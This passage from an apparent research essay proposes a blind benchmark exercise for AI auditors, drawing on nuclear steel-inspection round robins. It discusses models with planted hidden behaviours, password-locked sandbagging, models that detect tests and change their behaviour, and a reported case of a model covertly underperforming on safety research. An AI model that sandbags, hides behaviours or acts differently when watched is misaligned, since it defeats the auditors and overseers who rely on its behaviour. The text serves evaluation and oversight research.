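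These results are weak evidence of how good auditors are in general. The saboteurs in the last game had no training in concealment, while the British builders set out to fool the auditors. The samples are also tiny. Classifying five models by coin toss would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first British result could be bad luck. Only the 2025 game had several teams, and with a single team nobody can separate the auditors' skill from the difficulty of the problem.

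The logs were more informative than the totals. In the British game, the auditors flagged all three innocent models because the planted oddities looked suspicious. In the January game, the automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging thousands of transcripts hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

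AuditBench makes such games repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, and the agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Its success rate ranged from 22% to 58%, depending on the tools. The results also showed something like a user effect. The agent succeeded about 35% of the time with or without a plain text-completion tool, and when it had the tool, it never used it in two thirds of the runs. When another model wrote a varied set of inputs for the same technique, the success rate rose to 58%.

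### What happened when inspectors looked for planted flaws

The nuclear exercise most similar to an auditing game is PISC, the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components, whose organisers hid flaws in thick steel and later cut it open. In its second phase, 50 teams from 15 countries inspected four assemblies with 120 flaws, mostly by sending ultrasound into the steel and reading the echoes. Crutzen reports in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* that the teams' estimates of the flaws' locations and sizes varied widely. The errors were worse for a flaw's length than for its height.

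Some of the variation had clear causes. Teams detected more flaws when they reported weaker echoes, and procedures that took longer and used highly qualified staff generally did better. The best procedures came close to perfect detection, but most took several weeks to process the data. One team, which did such inspections up to 20 times a year, scanned an assembly in less than an hour and still got good results.

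The third phase included a trial on stainless steel pipes in 1989 and 1990, with 23 teams and 26 flaws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability* (ISI stands for in-service inspection) gives ten teams' results on 15 of the flaws as an illustration. The worst team found 21% of the flaws it inspected and the best found 47%. Detection rates varied far more between flaws than between teams. Eight of the flaws were found by none of the teams, and four were found by every team that inspected them.

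The teams also sized flaws poorly. When the true depth of a flaw increased by 1 mm, the average reported depth rose by only 0.28 mm, and teams would typically report a 14 mm flaw as about 7 mm deep. Four of the 23 teams did much better, but nothing distinguished their procedures from those of the other teams. In an American trial a few years earlier, inspectors who had just finished a training course came close to the ideal, a 1 mm rise in reported depth for each extra 1 mm of true depth. But they already knew where each flaw was, and one large flaw strongly influenced the result.

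The pattern of detections matters for the design of an AI exercise. Suppose six teams inspect six flaws, and overall they detect half. If the 36 inspections were independent, the standard error of the detection rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{36}}\approx8\%$$

But if every team finds the same three flaws and misses the other three, there are really only six independent results, and the standard error is

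$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{6}}\approx20\%$$

In that case, only more flaws would help, not more teams. Repeated inspection is also less useful than it seems, because inspections may miss the same flaws. Three independent inspections, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it 12.5% of the time, but if half of the flaws are invisible to everyone, three inspections still miss that half.

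Hidden behaviours in AI models seem to vary in the same way. With ordinary conversation alone, the AuditBench agent identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Adding one tool exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. An exercise with a single planted behaviour would therefore reveal little about how well auditors detect other behaviours, however many teams took part.

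A planted flaw can also differ from what its makers intended. Fong, of the US National Bureau of Standards, checked 15 flaws implanted in a steel plate, using measurements taken after the plate had been cut into sections. The method of making the flaws was reliable for slag, a kind of impurity, but it produced cracks with unsatisfactory dimensions. A team that reported the true size of such a crack would have looked wrong if the organisers had relied on the drawings.

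The same problem has appeared in AI. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that all their main models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models, comparing them with the unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the unmodified model's. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been nearly right.

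Taylor and colleagues built such a check into the rules. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher on some test when the prompt contained the password, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The password could not contain any help with the task. An innocent model could not score more than five points below the model it was built from.

### Trials with people and behaviour after release

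Planted behaviours test whether evaluators can find them, but a regulator may want to know whether a model would help people do harm. A controlled trial can measure this. The organisers randomly give half the participants the AI model and the other half only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do on a task. Evaluators who have tested the model in the usual ways could predict the difference before anyone knows the results.

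This would be a standard problem in the full sense, because the teams would predict the result of a resource-intensive experiment using a method that needs far fewer resources. One trial could serve many teams, as one LOFT test served many codes. Blinding would also be easy, since the result would not exist when the teams submitted their predictions.

Precision is the main difficulty. Suppose that 40% of those with the model complete the task, compared with 25% of the others, and each group has 50 people. The 95% margin of error on the difference of 15 points is

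$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{50}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{50}}\approx18\ \text{points}$$

Predictions of no effect and of a 30-point effect would both agree with this measurement. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 660 people in each group. The result also depends on who takes part, because beginners and specialists may benefit differently from the same model.

The third candidate is a model's behavior after release. Teams would predict beforehand how often the model will, for instance, delete a user's files without permission, and an independent group would later count the cases in a random sample of real use. Like the accident at Doel 2, this reference would involve no scaling, but its records would have similar weaknesses. The developer holds the data, privacy limits who can read them, and the developer may change the model or its safeguards during the counting period.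 A worrying prediction could even lead the developer to fix the problem, which would make the prediction wrong.

Rare behaviours are also hard to count. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations contain about ten cases. A judge model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would add about a hundred false positives. People would have to check every flagged conversation, and they would still not find the cases the judge had missed.

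Planted behaviours are the best place to start, because organisers can measure them repeatedly and keep the answer secret at modest cost. Like a separate effects test, an exercise with planted behaviours makes errors easier to trace but does not resemble the full problem. Once teams had shown that they could handle this simpler task, they could try to predict the results of trials with people and behaviour after release.

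### A worked protocol

The host could be one of the government institutes that ran the joint tests. The American institute brought members of the institutes' network together with industry in December 2025 to identify good practice, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The host would not take part in the exercise. One group would plant the behaviours and a second would measure them, so that the reference did not depend on what the builders intended.

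Twelve models would be a reasonable number, eight with planted behaviours and four without. Clean specimens are standard in steel inspection, where a later trial described by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included three among its 22 test blocks. The builders should use more than one original model and more than one training method. They would freeze the weights and publish a digital fingerprint of each file so every team could confirm it had the same version. The specification would also fix the software that runs the models, because software differences can change the output.

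Each toolset needs at least three teams, assigned at random where possible, so that the host can separate the teams' skill from the quality of the tools. Untested tools could have a separate track. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided a more recent inspection trial this way, using blind tests for established techniques and open tests for new ones.

In the first stage, each team would search for planted behaviours. For every model, it would register a description of its findings and a probability that the model was one of the eight. The host could score the probabilities by their squared error. A team that gave 90% to a model with a planted behaviour would have an error of $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$, but if the model was clean the error would be $0.9^2=0.81$. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, so confidence would improve a team's score only when it was justified. Every team would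 have to get the same hints, because hints can change the result greatly. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to pick the compromised one of two similar models, and one family of methods was right every time, but it relied on hints from the builders.

In the second stage, the host would reveal the behaviour and ask the teams how often it occurs. The American trial of the 1980s also separated finding a flaw from measuring its depth, which lets teams that missed the flaw still contribute measurements. The specification would define a large set of situations, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet, and all trials would be drawn at random from that set.

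Suppose the host has run 10,000 trials that it withholds, and the behaviour occurred in 200 of them, or 2%. Each team may run 1,000 trials of its own. If a team makes no mistakes, the standard error of its result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}}\approx0.44\%$$

The host's figure has a standard error of 0.14%. Allowing for this and each team's own standard error, 95% of teams should get results between about 1.1% and 2.9% if only chance separates them. A wider scatter suggests differences in method.

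For example, six teams might report 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 3.5 and 4.7%. Four of them are outside the expected range, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 exercises. The standard deviation of the six results is 1.63 points, and removing the part due to chance leaves

$$\sqrt{1.63^2-0.44^2}\approx1.57\ \text{points}$$

Nearly all of the scatter therefore comes from differences in what the teams did. Their average is 2.2%, close to the reference, so the average alone would not have shown the scatter.

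A team can also be right by accident. If the behaviour occurs with frequency $p$, and a judge model recognises a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the team will measure

$$p_{\text{measured}}=sp+f(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 2%, $s$ = 50% and $f$ = 1%, the result is 1.98%. This is close to the true 2% even though the judge misses half of the cases, because its false positives nearly offset the misses. In a second model where the behaviour occurs in 10% of trials, the same judge would give 5.9%. The host should therefore plant behaviours at several frequencies, much as counterpart tests at several scales expose errors that cancel out at a single scale. It should also prefer behaviours that a simple program can recognise, such as a coded message in the output, so that its own 10,000 verdicts do not depend on a judge model.

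The third stage would bring the exercise closer to real safety decisions. Teams would use what they learned in one setting, such as conversation, to predict the frequency in an untested one, such as long tasks with computer access. They would give a best estimate and a 90% range for each model. Over twelve models, about one result outside its range would be normal, and five would indicate overconfidence.

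Afterwards the teams would exchange complete logs, including failed runs and discarded prompts. At a joint post-mortem, one team could run another's judge on its own transcripts to see whether the judge or the choice of prompts had caused a difference between their results. In an open phase, teams would then try to correct their results one change at a time, which participants in ISP-50 did not do.

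The work would be feasible for an international group. The British auditors had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours for each. At the same rate, twelve teams each auditing twelve models would need about 6,900 hours, or roughly four person-years. Building the models and running the reference trials would add to this.

### Objections

Mass, momentum and energy obey the same conservation laws in a small test facility as in a full-size plant, so engineers have some basis for applying results from one to the other. No such law connects an AI model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in use, or one model's behaviour with another's, and no protocol can remove this difference.

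The evidence so far suggests that results may not carry over well from one model to another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Anthropic's 2025 game on a different base and with a simpler training method. Two techniques that revealed information about the hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original almost never worked on the copy. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell from 51% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22% for the hardest. PREMIUM's uncertainty ranges failed in a similar way when participants moved from FEBA to PERICLES.

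A good result would support only the conclusion that a team can find and measure behaviours like the planted ones in models like those tested. This is still useful to know, because a team that misses a planted behaviour occurring in one response out of fifty gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in a new model.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. This could distort the reference as well as the teams' results, because the host's 10,000 trials are also tests. The host could base its trials on records of real work, as Treutlein and colleagues did when they trained their saboteurs. It could also plant a behaviour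 that disappears when the prompt looks like a test, then see which teams notice.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a related problem. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It may work less well on models that underperform for reasons of their own than on models that underperform unless given a password.

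Many auditors now use AI agents to investigate, and these agents can have the same fault. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A team that relied on such a model might blame its method for a failure that came from the agent. The host could ask each team to try its agent first on a practice model with a known behaviour, and later to repeat part of its work with an agent from another developer.

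Published problems can leak into the data that developers use to train later models, so an AI system may come to know the answer. A nuclear test keeps its value for decades because publishing the results does not change how a pipe behaves. Human auditors have the same limitation as AI systems, since they cannot repeat a game once they know the solution, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out. Each exercise would therefore need new behaviours, which the host would keep secret until the post-mortem. Old problems would remain useful for training new staff, as the results of open exercises are.

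A planted behaviour may also differ from one that arises by itself. PISC had this problem with its artificial flaws. Some of the implanted cracks had unrealistic tips and were easier to deal with than smooth cracks with sharp edges. Crutzen reports that ultrasonic echoes from the artificial smooth cracks resembled those from real fatigue cracks, which made the artificial ones a good basis for testing.

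For AI, even the direction of the bias is unclear. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internal workings. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that reason openly about whether to underperform. Organisers could include a few natural cases, such as a fault that a developer found in an old model but never published. If teams ranked in much the same order on natural and planted cases, the planted ones would be a reasonable substitute.

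Speed is another concern, since CSNI allows about two years for an exercise and a leading AI model may be out of date well before then. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. But the exercise would test methods and teams, which change more slowly than models. It could also run much faster because nobody has to build a facility. The whole exercise could take five months, with two months to plant and measure the behaviours, six weeks for the teams' work and six weeks for the post-mortem. The host would still have to repeat it regularly, since a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

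A team testing for dangerous capabilities cannot publish logs that show how to get a model to explain the production of a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party, whose statement appears in the public report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review for sensitive material, and weaker claims where even that is impossible. A standard problem can often avoid the issue by using a harmless substitute. In the British game, the hidden performance was on ordinary tests with clear right answers, and detecting a hidden skill is much the same task whether the skill is arithmetic or chemistry. However, a harmless substitute cannot show whether a model would actually help somebody make a weapon.

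### Assessors inside the laboratories

Some outside evaluators now work within AI companies and could take part in a standard problem. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

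The main reason to include embedded assessors is their access. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the methods that showed promise require deeper access than outside testers often get, such as the ability to read a model's internal activity or train it further. An exercise could measure how much this access helps by having embedded assessors and outside teams examine the same planted models, the first group with full access and the second through conversation alone. If both did equally well, a regulator would have less reason to insist on full access.

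Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, so for a standard problem the company would have to agree beforehand that the predictions and scores will be published on a fixed date, whatever they show. Embedded assessors might also hear about the planted behaviours from colleagues, so somebody outside the company should choose the behaviours and hold the reference results. The company could still supply the computers and a recent model, which an outside host might not be able to get.
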